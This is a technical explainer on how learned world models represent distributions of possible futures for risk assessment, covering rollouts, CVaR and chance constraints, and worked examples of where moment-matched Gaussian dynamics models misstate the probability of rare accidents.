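# Modelling and testing the distribution of possible futures in learned world models, for risk assessment

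## What a world model predicts and what a risk estimate needs from it

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next in an environment, given the present situation and an action. The environment may be a road, a kitchen counter, a warehouse or a video game. Engineers train these models on recordings of past behaviour, such as video, sensor logs or robot movements, and then test actions in the model before taking them in the real world. To estimate the risk of an action that could hurt someone, they need to know how probable the harmful futures are and how bad they would be. The most likely future is of little use for this, because in most dangerous situations it is one in which nobody is hurt.

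*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 163 works on how world models fail, how attackers can exploit them and how to test them. It defines a world model using the *state* $s_t$, which is the condition of the environment at time $t$ (positions, speeds, which objects are touching), and the *action* $a_t$ that the agent takes. Given both, the model estimates the probabilities of the possible next states. This estimate is its *transition distribution*, $p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, where $\theta$ are the parameters learned in training. A model may also predict the next camera image, a reward, and a safety cost, which is a number that rises when something harmful happens.

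An agent seldom observes the whole state, such as when a parked van hides a child from its camera. World models therefore build an internal state from the history of observations and actions, and many predict entirely in this compressed representation, called a *latent space*, instead of in pixels. Wang and colleagues point out that this compression can be dangerous, because two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in the variable that determines which action is safe. For example, a robot rewarded for moving cups can predict its reward without representing whether the coffee in them is hot. If the internal state omits that distinction, later sampling cannot recover it.

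### From one step to a whole future

To predict more than one step ahead, the model runs on its own output. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model first encodes a real observation into an internal state. A *policy*, the rule that picks actions, then supplies an action, and the model draws the next state at random from the transition distribution. These last two steps repeat from each new state until the horizon $H$. Each full run to the horizon is a *rollout*, a single sampled future. A thousand rollouts from the same start give a thousand futures, which differ because the random draws differ.

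The *trajectory distribution* gives the probabilities of all these futures, over every time step and every variable together. It factorises into steps:

$$p_\theta^{\pi}(s_{1:H},a_{0:H-1}\mid s_0)=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. If the actions are fixed and the three steps of a future have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of that future is their product, 0.36. The formula assumes that each state contains all past information relevant to predicting the next one. If it doesn't, the model must also condition each step on the history.

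The policy is a factor in the product, so a risk figure depends on both the model and the policy. The same model gives different trajectory distributions for a cautious driver and a reckless one. The factor $p_\theta$ also has to describe what an action *causes*. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) points out that a predictor fitted to observed data does not automatically do this. In driving logs, people brake hard mostly when someone has stepped into the road. If the driver saw that person but the recording does not show them, a model fitted to the logs can learn to associate hard braking with people in the road, and then predict that braking makes the road more dangerous.

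### Three uses

In *planning*, a search procedure tries out many action sequences in the model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. The planner sampled sequences of flaps, kept those with the best predicted survival and reward, sampled again near them, executed only the first action and started over from the next frame. It reached 100 pipes, the stopping point, in all ten test games. Comparison models trained to predict a single next state by squared error cleared at most one pipe. Planning is sensitive to a model's errors because the search picks the best forecast from hundreds of candidates, and a forecast can rank first because the model is wrong about it. Wang and colleagues call this model exploitation.

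A policy can also *train on imagined experience*. In *DexWAC* (2026), a system for dexterous robot manipulation, each imagined episode begins from a real observation. The policy proposes a short chunk of actions, and the world model predicts the next latent observation and the robot's own state. *DexWAC* keeps these episodes short because errors compound from step to step. Training this way can greatly reduce real trial and error. In *WorldSample* (2026), a robot that learned partly from generated experience reached 95% success with 50% fewer real steps than the baseline on an insertion task and 33% fewer on a sorting task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, distinguishes this use from planning because a bad forecast in planning affects the current action, whereas one in imagined training carries over into the policy itself.

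The third use, *evaluating a system in simulation*, is the most closely linked to risk assessment. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 90 real sessions for each of six robot policies. For each session, they gave their world model only the first observation and the policy's actions, had it generate the rest as video, and had GPT-5 judge from the video whether the robot had succeeded. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983. They also note that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which leaves a model few failures to learn from.

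A correlation that high is good evidence that a world model can tell better policies from worse ones. It is weaker evidence about risk, because a model that halved every success rate would still correlate perfectly with reality. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind checked a video model against more than 1,600 real trials and found that it ranked the policies correctly but underestimated their absolute success rates. The team also used the model to search for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes, which requires plausible failures but not accurate success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) accordingly lists the ranking of policies, the prediction of success and the risk profile as what an evaluator should preserve.

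A world model can be accurate enough to rank policies but too inaccurate to estimate the probability of an unlikely accident. In *PrimeSim* (2026), one of the better results, a world model ranked eight policies in exactly the same order as a reference simulator, and its success rates differed from the simulator's by 2.8 percentage points on average. That error is small for choosing among these policies, whose success rates ranged from 29% to 85%, but it is larger than the entire probability of an accident that happens 2% of the time.

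### The vocabulary of uncertain futures

Suppose a vehicle approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb. The pedestrian will stay there with probability 98% and step into the road with probability 2%. The two cases look the same in the camera image.

A *marginal distribution* describes one variable at one time, such as where the pedestrian will be two seconds from now. A *joint distribution* describes several variables together, such as the positions of the pedestrian and the car at each moment of the next five seconds. The probability of a collision depends on the joint distribution, because a collision requires both to be in the same place at the same time. The pedestrian staying put and the pedestrian stepping out are two *modes*, separate clusters of likely futures with little in between. The *tail* is the rare, extreme part of a distribution, such as a braking distance three times the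 usual one on black ice. A tail is heavy if its probability falls off more slowly than exponentially. With an exponential tail, every further ten metres of braking distance reduces the remaining probability by the same proportion. With a heavy tail, that proportion shrinks as the distance grows, so very long distances remain plausible.

Correct marginals do not guarantee a correct joint distribution. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that will pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. If each side is equally likely, then at two successive moments the robot is on the left both times or on the right both times, with probability 50% each. A model that draws the side independently at each moment also puts the robot on the left half the time at either moment, so both of its marginals are correct. But in half of its futures the robot switches sides, passing through the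 obstacle.

*Total variation distance* measures such a discrepancy as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. For the robot it is 0.5, because the event "switches sides" has probability 0 in reality and 0.5 in the model. For the pedestrian, a model that left out stepping into the road would have a distance of only 0.02, even though it omitted the only dangerous outcome.

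Uncertainty also differs by source. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance or from detail that the model does not observe. More training data of the same kind would not remove it, because pedestrians who look identical will still do different things. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it, as when the person at the kerb is riding a kind of scooter that never appeared in training. The boundary between the two depends on the sensors. A camera sharp enough to show which way a pedestrian is looking would make some of the variation in behaviour predictable. Wang and colleagues add that the two types require different responses. Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to gather information or restrict operation, while aleatoric uncertainty may require a larger safety margin however much data is collected.

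*Calibration* means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model gives each of 1,000 pedestrians a 2% probability of stepping out, about 20 should do so. *Coverage* is the same idea for intervals. If a model issues 90% intervals for the pedestrian's position, about 90 out of 100 true positions should fall inside them.

Calibration and interval coverage can both look right overall while the predictions for dangerous cases are wrong. If 2% of pedestrians step into the road, a model that gives every pedestrian a 2% chance of doing so is calibrated on average, even if people running for a bus step out 20% of the time. Similarly, a 98% interval that covered only the kerb would have the right coverage but miss every pedestrian who stepped out. For this reason, Wang and colleagues want calibration broken down by hazard, horizon and severity.

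### Turning a risk question into a number

Mao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models*, write the basic safety question as a yes-or-no test on the state, for example whether a robot is clear of an obstacle, which has to hold at every step up to a horizon. They also explain why the usual measure of a world model's accuracy, the squared error averaged over all pixels of the predicted image, says little about it: a car displaced by a few pixels hardly changes the average, and those pixels may be the collision. Call the set of states that fail the test the forbidden region $F$. The risk question becomes a probability over whole trajectories,

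$$P_{\text{enter}}=\Pr\left(s_t\in F\ \text{for at least one}\ t\le H\right),$$

and the estimate from rollouts is the share of them that touch $F$ at least once.

This figure is the probability of being in the forbidden region at one or more time steps, so it depends on how outcomes at different steps are related. With ten steps and a 1% probability of being in the region at each, the answer is 1% if the same 1% of futures are in the region at every step, 9.6% if the steps are independent, and 10% if no future is in the region more than once. The marginals are identical in all three cases, so validating a model one time step at a time cannot distinguish between answers that differ by up to a factor of ten.

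Regulators and engineers often want a limit on the probability, called a *chance constraint*, more than its exact value. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires the total safety cost of a trajectory, with later costs discounted, to stay within a budget $d$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whether a system meets this constraint depends on how much probability the model assigns to costs above $d$, not on how far above $d$ they are.

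*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, does take account of that. It is the expected loss in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases, here the worst 5%. Han, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Propagation Planning for Budgeted Tail-Risk Evaluation*, use the standard formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_v\left\{v+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(X-v)^+\right]\right\},$$

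where $X$ is the cost of a trajectory and $(X-v)^+$ is the amount by which it exceeds $v$, or zero if it does not. The minimum falls where $v$ is the threshold that separates the worst 5% from the rest.

A small example shows how the quantities differ. A warehouse robot brakes towards the edge of a loading dock two metres away. In 99 futures out of 100, it stops after one metre. In the other, a wheel slips on oil and the robot would need five metres to stop, so it goes over the edge, which costs 10,000. The worst five futures in a hundred consist of one fall and four safe stops, so the CVaR is 10,000 divided by five, or 2,000. The formula gives the same result, because with $v=0$ the expected excess is 100, and 100 divided by 0.05 is 2,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

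| Assumption about the robot | Probability of harm | Within a 1.5% limit? | Expected cost | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a fall costing 10,000 | 1% | yes | 100 | 2,000 |
| The fall is twice as likely | 2% | no | 200 | 4,000 |
| The fall is twice as costly | 1% | yes | 200 | 4,000 |
| 10% chance of a scrape costing 1,000, no falls | 10% | no | 100 | 1,000 |
| The model leaves out the slip | 0% | yes | 0 | 0 |

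A limit on the probability of harm does not account for severity, so making a fall twice as harmful doesn't change whether a plan meets the limit. Expected cost can be the same for a rare fall and a common scrape. CVaR can distinguish them, but only if the model gets both the probability and the severity of extreme futures right, and it has the least data on those futures. Wang and colleagues warn that such criteria are not interchangeable, because a plan can meet a limit on expected cost while permitting a few catastrophic trajectories.

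CVaR is also the most sensitive to small errors in the distribution. If the model's trajectory distribution is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one, and every trajectory's cost is between 0 and $C$, then the probability of any event is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the expected cost by at most $\varepsilon C$, and the CVaR by at most $\varepsilon C/\alpha$. For the worst 5%, the CVaR bound is twenty times the bound on expected cost. The model without the slip reaches the CVaR bound. Its distance from the true distribution is 0.01, and it gives a CVaR of zero when the true value is $0.01\times 10{,}000/0.05=2{,}000$.

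Engineers sometimes use CVaR to enforce a chance constraint. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes a planner for autonomous driving whose predictor supplies sampled futures without a probability for each. The number of samples that break a safety rule jumps as the plan changes, which makes it hard for a gradient-based optimiser to use, so the planner limits the CVaR of the violation instead. This constraint is conservative, because if the average violation over the worst share $\delta$ of futures is zero or less, the probability of a violation cannot exceed $\delta$.

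### The average future and the average cost

A risk estimate needs the distribution of futures because the cost of the average future can differ from the average cost over all futures. At the loading dock, the average stopping distance is $0.99\times 1+0.01\times 5=1.04$ metres, well short of the edge, so the average future has a cost of zero. The average cost over the futures is 100, because it includes the 1% chance of a fall. With Huang's robot, the average future overstates the cost, since averaging a path to the left of the obstacle with one to the right gives a path straight through it, a certain collision that occurs in none of the real futures. The two calculations always agree only when cost rises linearly with the predicted quantity, and the cost of an accident does not.

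Han and colleagues tested how planning from a single forecast affects decisions. They simulated an inventory problem with skewed demand, where running out of stock cost ten times as much as holding it. One planner followed a single forecast that left out random disturbances, and another weighed a range of disturbance levels, including bad ones. In the worst 10% of episodes, the single-forecast planner's costs averaged 270, against 163 for the other planner. Over all episodes, the single-forecast planner had the lower average, 63 against 141. Planning for a range of disturbances therefore reduced costs in the worst episodes but more than doubled the overall average. Whether that protection is worth the higher average cost depends on values and can't be determined from a world model.

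A related shortcut calculates the tail risk of each time step and adds up the results. According to Han and colleagues, this is cautious because the sum of per-step CVaRs is never smaller than the CVaR of the total cost. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) warns that per-step CVaR may understate the risk of the whole trajectory when costs are strongly correlated over time. Both claims can hold because the two methods average at different points. For example, a fault might be present in 5% of futures, show itself at the outset, and then add a cost of 1 at each of ten steps. Across all futures, the worst 5% cost 1 at every step, so the per-step CVaRs sum to 10, the same as the CVaR of the total. A planner that recalculates at each step from what it has observed by then has no uncertainty left about the cost, which is 1 if the fault is present and 0 if not.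 Averaged over futures, that gives 0.05 per step and 0.5 in total, a twentieth of the CVaR of the total cost.

Even a correctly computed risk estimate needs support from evidence outside the model. Wang and colleagues argue that a risk budget of five percent is meaningful only if violations occur at that rate in deployment conditions and the cost reflects their severity. A system can also fail at stages other than prediction. The survey follows a decision through six stages, from data and internal state through prediction and planning to execution and later updates. An accurate forecast does not help if the cost function omits the harm in question or the brakes respond too late. None of the evaluation resources the survey examined measured all of the following under one definition of the hazard: the validity of the internal state, the ranking of alternative actions, physical harm, timely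 intervention, and recovery across updates.

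## Deciding whether a Gaussian model is good enough

A Gaussian dynamics model describes the next state with a bell curve. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean $\mu_\theta(s_t,a_t)$, which is the centre of the prediction, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_\theta(s_t,a_t)$, which contains the variance of every variable and the covariance of every pair:

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(s_t,a_t),\,\Sigma_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

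The mean and covariance that a Gaussian model outputs determine the whole transition distribution, including the probability of any dangerous outcome. This makes the model easy to use but risky to rely on, because two sets of futures with the same means and covariances get the same risk figure even if they differ in other ways.

Gaussian models simplify calculation considerably. A linear transformation of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so if the dynamics are linear, $s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+\text{noise}$, a Gaussian state stays Gaussian at every step. Its mean becomes $A\mu+Ba_t$ and its covariance $A\Sigma A^\top+Q$, where $Q$ is the covariance of the noise. A planner can then calculate a collision probability without drawing any samples. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) models each obstacle's predicted position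 as Gaussian for this reason, while acknowledging that the true distribution may have another shape. Its planner uses the resulting probability to decide which obstacles get more computation, and a rough estimate is enough for that. According to *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026), motion planners often treat the positions and speeds of other vehicles as Gaussian too. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), the assumption saves even more work, because identifying the mean is then enough to determine the entire transition distribution.

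### What training converges to

Many world models output a single next state and no spread at all. Engineers usually train them on squared error. If the outcome is $Y$ and the prediction is $c$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-c)^2\right]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\left(\mathbb{E}[Y]-c\right)^2$$

The first term does not depend on $c$, so the best prediction is the mean of $Y$ given the present state and action, called the *conditional mean*. If the pedestrian from the earlier example stays at the kerb (0 m) with probability 98% and otherwise ends up 5 m into the road, the conditional mean is 0.1 m. Training on absolute error gives the median instead, which is within a centimetre of the kerb. Neither prediction shows that the pedestrian could end up 5 m into the road. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) notes that most existing world models that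 predict in latent space are still deterministic.

Averaging possible future images produces a blur. *Learning Multimodal Transition Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) describes a network trained on squared error to predict frames of the game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the ghosts choose a direction at random at each junction. The network averaged the possible directions, and within a few frames the ghosts had vanished from its predictions.

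A Gaussian network also learns the spread. For each recorded transition to a next state $s'$, its usual training loss is

$$(\mu-s')^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-s')+\log\det\Sigma$$

The first term penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted spread, and the second penalises a large spread. For a single variable, setting the derivatives of the expected loss to zero gives $\mu=\mathbb{E}[Y]$ and $\sigma^2=\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training therefore produces the Gaussian with the true mean and variance. Replacing a distribution with that Gaussian is called *moment matching*. The failures below are all calculated for the moment-matched Gaussian, so neither more data nor better training would remove them.

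### Ensembles of Gaussian networks

The standard way to add epistemic uncertainty is to train several Gaussian networks. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced the best-known version, PETS. They trained five networks, each on its own resample of the data drawn with replacement. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and to diverge elsewhere. The total variance of a prediction then splits into two parts:

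$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\text{variance of the networks' means}}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\text{mean of the networks' variances}}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

PETS made 20 rollouts for each candidate action sequence and replanned after every action. On a simulated running robot, it needed 8 times fewer samples than one leading method without a world model and 125 times fewer than another.

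Chua and colleagues made rollouts either by switching to a randomly chosen network at every step or by keeping the same network throughout. The choice matters for risk because it changes how errors accumulate. Suppose the networks' systematic errors in position have a standard deviation of 0.1 m per step. After ten steps, the standard deviation of the total error is 1 m if each rollout keeps its network, but 0.32 m if it switches, because the errors then partly cancel. The real dynamics do not change from step to step, so keeping one network represents ignorance about them more faithfully.

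Eight years later, this design is still commonly used for systems whose state is a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Gaussian ensemble as typical of methods that learn a policy from recorded data alone. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) follows the same protocol with a pool of 100 networks.

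As *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) points out, the combined prediction of an ensemble is a mixture of Gaussians, one per network. This mixture can represent separate futures where the networks disagree, but randomness in the world does not make them disagree. They all train with the same loss on nearly the same data, so they converge to nearly the same mean and variance. Even if 2.5% of the pedestrians in one network's resampled data stepped out, instead of 2%, that network would put the probability of a pedestrian being more than 4 m into the road at about 2 in a million.

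Using too few rollouts is a separate problem. Twenty are enough to compare average rewards, but even with a perfect model, two in three sets of 20 would include no rollout where the pedestrian steps out.

### Three failures worked out

**A missed danger.** The pedestrian is at 0 m with probability 98% or at 5 m with probability 2%. Each position has a spread (standard deviation) of 0.3 m, and a car will hit anyone beyond 4 m. The mean is $0.02\times5=0.1$ m. The variance is the spread within each mode plus the contribution of the distance between them:

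$$\sigma^2=0.3^2+0.98\times0.02\times5^2=0.09+0.49=0.58,\qquad \sigma=0.762\text{ m}$$

The danger threshold is therefore $(4-0.1)/0.762=5.12$ standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian gives a probability of about $1.5\times10^{-7}$ to anything beyond that. The true probability is about 2%, because almost all of the mode at 5 m lies beyond the threshold. The model understates the risk by a factor of about 130,000, so the plan would appear to meet a risk limit of one in a million.

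A Gaussian model can raise a false alarm when the possible futures form two separate groups. For example, an object will pass a robot at 2 m to the left or 2 m to the right, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 0.3 m around each path. It does harm if it comes within 0.5 m of the robot's centre. The mean position is 0 and the variance is $0.09+2^2=4.09$, so the fitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of 2.02 m. The danger zone extends 0.25 of these standard deviations to each side of the mean, where the Gaussian's density is highest, so the Gaussian gives it a probability of about 20%. To do harm, the object would actually have to stray 1.5 m from its path, which is five times the standard deviation around that path and has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. A planner using the Gaussian would therefore stop the robot when there is almost no risk.

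**A heavy tail.** A distribution can have a single mode and still defeat a Gaussian. The Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom is bell-shaped, but far from the centre its tail probability falls only with the cube of the distance. The probability of a value more than $k$ standard deviations above its mean is

$$\Pr(X>\mu+k\sigma)=\frac12-\frac1\pi\left(\arctan k+\frac{k}{1+k^2}\right)$$

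For $k=5$ this is $0.5-(1.3734+0.1923)/\pi=0.0016$.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.69% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 3 in 10 million |
| 10 | 0.02% | less than 1 in $10^{23}$ |

The Gaussian gives a higher probability than the Student-t to errors beyond two standard deviations, so a test on ordinary outcomes would not reveal a problem. If a model made ten predictions a second with independent errors, errors of more than five standard deviations in one direction would occur about once a minute under the Student-t and once every four days under the Gaussian.

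The rarer a danger is, the more a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance can understate its probability. Suppose the danger is that an outcome exceeds a single threshold. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with finite variance, the probability of exceeding the mean by $k$ standard deviations or more is at most $1/(1+k^2)$. A threshold that the outcome exceeds with probability $p$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean. If the true probability is 40%, that limit is 1.2 standard deviations, so the Gaussian gives the danger a probability of at least 11%. This lower bound falls to 0.13% for a true probability of 10%, and to about one in a trillion for 2%.

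The guarantee does not cover dangers that lie between two thresholds. In *Beyond Semantic Classes* (2026), a simulated vehicle approached an obstacle with its controls fixed in advance and its friction uncertain. More than 40% of rollouts collided when the belief about friction had two modes, but fewer than 1% did when that belief was replaced by a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. If every friction value below some threshold had led to a collision, at least 11% of the Gaussian's rollouts would have collided. More likely, only a narrow band of friction values, close to one of the modes, leads to a collision.

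### The problem of dimension

A covariance matrix for $n$ variables has $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries. A 64 by 64 colour image has $64\times64\times3=12{,}288$ values, so its covariance matrix has about 75.5 million distinct entries, and the network would have to output a new matrix for every prediction.

| Predicted state | Variables | Entries in a full covariance | Entries in a diagonal one |
|---|---|---|---|
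| Weather at one station | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Simulated humanoid robot | 67 | 2,278 | 67 |
| Simulated dog | 223 | 24,976 | 223 |
| 64 by 64 colour image | 12,288 | 75,503,616 | 12,288 |

At four bytes per entry, the matrix for one small image takes about 300 megabytes. Engineers therefore often use a *diagonal* covariance, which keeps the variances and sets every covariance to zero. This makes the random errors of different variables independent within each step. Variables can still move together over a rollout, because the mean depends on the whole current state, but the model can't represent a random disturbance that affects several variables at once.

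A diagonal model, which ignores correlations between errors, can overstate or understate risk. Suppose two cars drive in a queue with an average gap of 6 m, and the predicted position of each has a standard deviation of 2 m. The variance of the gap is $2^2+2^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, because both cars respond to the same traffic, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.63 m and a collision is practically impossible. A diagonal model gives a standard deviation of 2.83 m and a collision probability of 1.7%. If the correlation were −0.5 instead, the true probability would be 4.2%, and the diagonal model would understate it.

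Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, trained a network called CLARA to forecast temperature, wind speed, humidity and two measures of air pressure at 96 Korean stations, from 1 to 48 hours ahead. CLARA outputs a Gaussian with a full covariance. Yi and Seo set the correlations to zero and left each variable's marginal distribution unchanged. The predicted spread of the difference between the two pressures became 9 times wider at one hour and 32 times wider at 48 hours. The probability density at the observed weather fell by a typical factor of 10 to 100 per station.

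### Planning with one Gaussian and with richer models

The worked examples show that a Gaussian can fail badly, but not how often this affects decisions. Wang, Jegelka and colleagues (2016), in *Focused Model-Learning and Planning for Non-Gaussian Continuous State-Action Systems*, tested a Gaussian model in a simple simulation. A robot chose a direction, and each move took it 5 units forward and 5 units sideways, to one side with probability 60% and to the other with probability 40%, with a variance of 2 around each landing point. One planner used a single Gaussian fitted to samples of this motion, and the other used a mixture of two Gaussians. Wang and colleagues then simulated 500 runs of each plan under the true dynamics.

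The planner with one Gaussian had a lower success rate and a lower reward. Its robot made extra manoeuvres or took longer routes to avoid obstacles it was unlikely to hit. The moment-matched Gaussian for the sideways movement has a mean of 1 and a variance of $2+0.6\times0.4\times10^2=26$, so it puts the probability of landing within 2 units of the straight line ahead at about 30%, when the robot actually lands there 1.7% of the time. This is the false alarm again, and it made the robot less successful as well as more cautious. The experiment was as favourable to the mixture as possible, because the true noise was itself a mixture of two Gaussians.

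Moerland and colleagues tested only prediction and left planning to later work. They used generative networks that sample a hidden code and decode it into an outcome. In a grid world with two randomly moving ghosts, the networks learned to predict several possible moves for the ghosts but a single result for each of the player's own moves. On a simpler problem, a baseline network trained on squared error predicted the average of the outcomes. That comparison shows the drawback of predicting a single point, but it doesn't show how a Gaussian with a learned variance would perform.

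Several modes can also appear in a system with no randomness. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, disabled one leg of a simulated four-legged robot and applied nearly the same action each time. The robot's next positions formed separate clusters, one for each possible disabled leg. Their model had several prediction heads, and training updated only the head that best fitted each stretch of movement. The planner then used whichever head had recently been most accurate. On unseen versions of this robot, the heads and selection rule together earned 3.5 times the return of the strongest comparison method, which combined PETS with a network that infers the current dynamics from recent experience.

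Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest recent comparison of a Gaussian model with a multimodal one, in *WIMLE*. Their multimodal model turns random noise into possible next states. In training, it generates several candidates for each recorded transition and adjusts only the nearest one, so different candidates learn to match different outcomes instead of their average. They then replaced this model with a Gaussian one and kept the rest of the system the same. On a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, the multimodal version performed significantly better. Its confidence in its predictions also rose as data accumulated, while the Gaussian's stayed nearly flat.

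The results of these planning experiments agree in direction and are good evidence that a Gaussian can make plans worse. However, the experiments all measured reward or success, not the accuracy of a probability for a rare accident. *Beyond Semantic Classes* also compared collision rates, but only in one constructed scenario. The size of the error in a real system's risk figure therefore still has to be measured case by case.

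### When a Gaussian is enough

A Gaussian is a sensible choice when the uncertainty comes from many small disturbances and the dynamics are nearly linear over the range of likely states. For example, when a vehicle holds its lane on a dry road, gusts, sensor noise and small steering errors add up to a roughly Gaussian distribution, and no single event sends the vehicle onto a different path. Contact breaks these conditions, because a gripper either catches the edge of a cup or misses it.

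Short steps also help, because less can happen in each one, and they let Gaussian models represent some separate futures. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) gives an example where every step has Gaussian noise but the average movement depends nonlinearly on position. Small random deviations near the start grow, and the 128 rollouts divide into two routes around an obstacle. Gaussian transitions can therefore produce a non-Gaussian distribution of trajectories. Applying moment matching to the whole set of rollouts after each step would merge the two routes. Chua and colleagues found that this worked well in low-dimensional tasks but was unreliable in higher-dimensional ones. Short steps do not make a Gaussian adequate if the jump happens within one step, as when a wheel hits oil.

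Frequent replanning makes a controller more tolerant of forecast errors, because each new observation corrects the forecast. PETS replanned at every step, which in most of its tasks meant every hundredth of a second. But replanning only helps if there is still time to act. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time, even if the next observation shows the pedestrian clearly. Replanning also cannot improve a risk assessment made in advance, which has to cover the whole horizon using only the information available at the start.

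Scarce data is another reason to use a simple model. If an outcome has a probability of 2%, a set of 100 recorded transitions contains two examples on average and none at all 13% of the time. With no examples, a flexible model cannot learn a second mode for that outcome, and it may fit a spurious one to noise. A Gaussian is no more accurate about the missing outcome, but its parameters are easier to estimate. The outcome's probability then has to be estimated from other evidence, such as accident statistics or deliberate tests.

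Yi and Seo's weather model, CLARA, shows how much a Gaussian can achieve in favourable conditions. It has about 28,000 parameters and trains in two minutes on one processor thread. Its *energy score*, a measure of error for joint forecasts, was 5.2% lower than that of a transformer of similar size. The transformer also had a Gaussian output, so this result does not show that a Gaussian beats a richer shape. A comparison with the European weather centre's ensemble, a set of simulated futures from a physical model, is more informative. At 6 to 12 hours, CLARA's errors for temperature, wind speed and humidity were 22–34% lower than the ensemble's, although the ensemble was not corrected for local conditions at each station. At 24 to 48 hours, the ensemble was better for temperature.

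Yi and Seo also forecast the probability of hot and dry conditions occurring together, which happened about 0.5% of the time. The learned correlations that were so valuable for the difference in pressure did not help with this rare combination, which is closer to what a risk assessment needs. From 6 hours ahead onwards, replacing them with simpler assumptions improved the forecasts by 1.4–4.2%.

### Checking the residuals

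A *residual* is the difference between the observed outcome and the predicted mean. The following checks need residuals from data the model was not trained on, and each starts by dividing the residual by the predicted standard deviation, $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$. If the Gaussian model is right, these standardised residuals follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

For several variables together, the corresponding quantity is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which also takes the predicted correlations into account:

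$$d^2=(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance between the outcome and the forecast should average the number of variables. For CLARA's five variables, it averaged 4.2 at one hour, so the forecasts were slightly too wide, and 6.3 at twelve hours, so they were too narrow. Yi and Seo corrected this by multiplying the covariance by a single factor for each forecast time, estimated on separate data. At twelve hours, the average deviation from the ideal value fell from 1.32 to 0.61.

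This check tests the size of the spread, so it cannot detect any of the three failures above, all of which have exactly the right variance. The usual coverage check does not detect them either, as the table shows.

| Quantity | Gaussian | Missed danger | False alarm | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of $z^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 95% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Share of residuals beyond 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.4% |
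| Kurtosis (average of $z^4$) | 3 | 35 | 1.1 | infinite |

All three models have at least the nominal coverage, so the top two rows alone might make them look cautious. The bottom two rows describe the shape of the residual distribution. Kurtosis well above 3 suggests a distant mode or a heavy tail, while kurtosis well below 3 suggests outcomes split into two groups. With 500 residuals, a Gaussian should produce one or two beyond three standard deviations, whereas the missed danger would produce about ten. If the tail is heavy, the sample kurtosis does not converge and tends to rise as more data arrive.

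A histogram shows the same things directly. In the missed-danger case, it has a narrow spike near zero and a small group at 6.4 standard deviations. In the false-alarm case, it has two peaks with nothing between them. Another common check is to plot the *probability integral transform*, which replaces each outcome with the probability the model gave to values at or below it. These probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Yi and Seo recommend checking them for each variable separately, because errors in different variables can cancel in the joint average.

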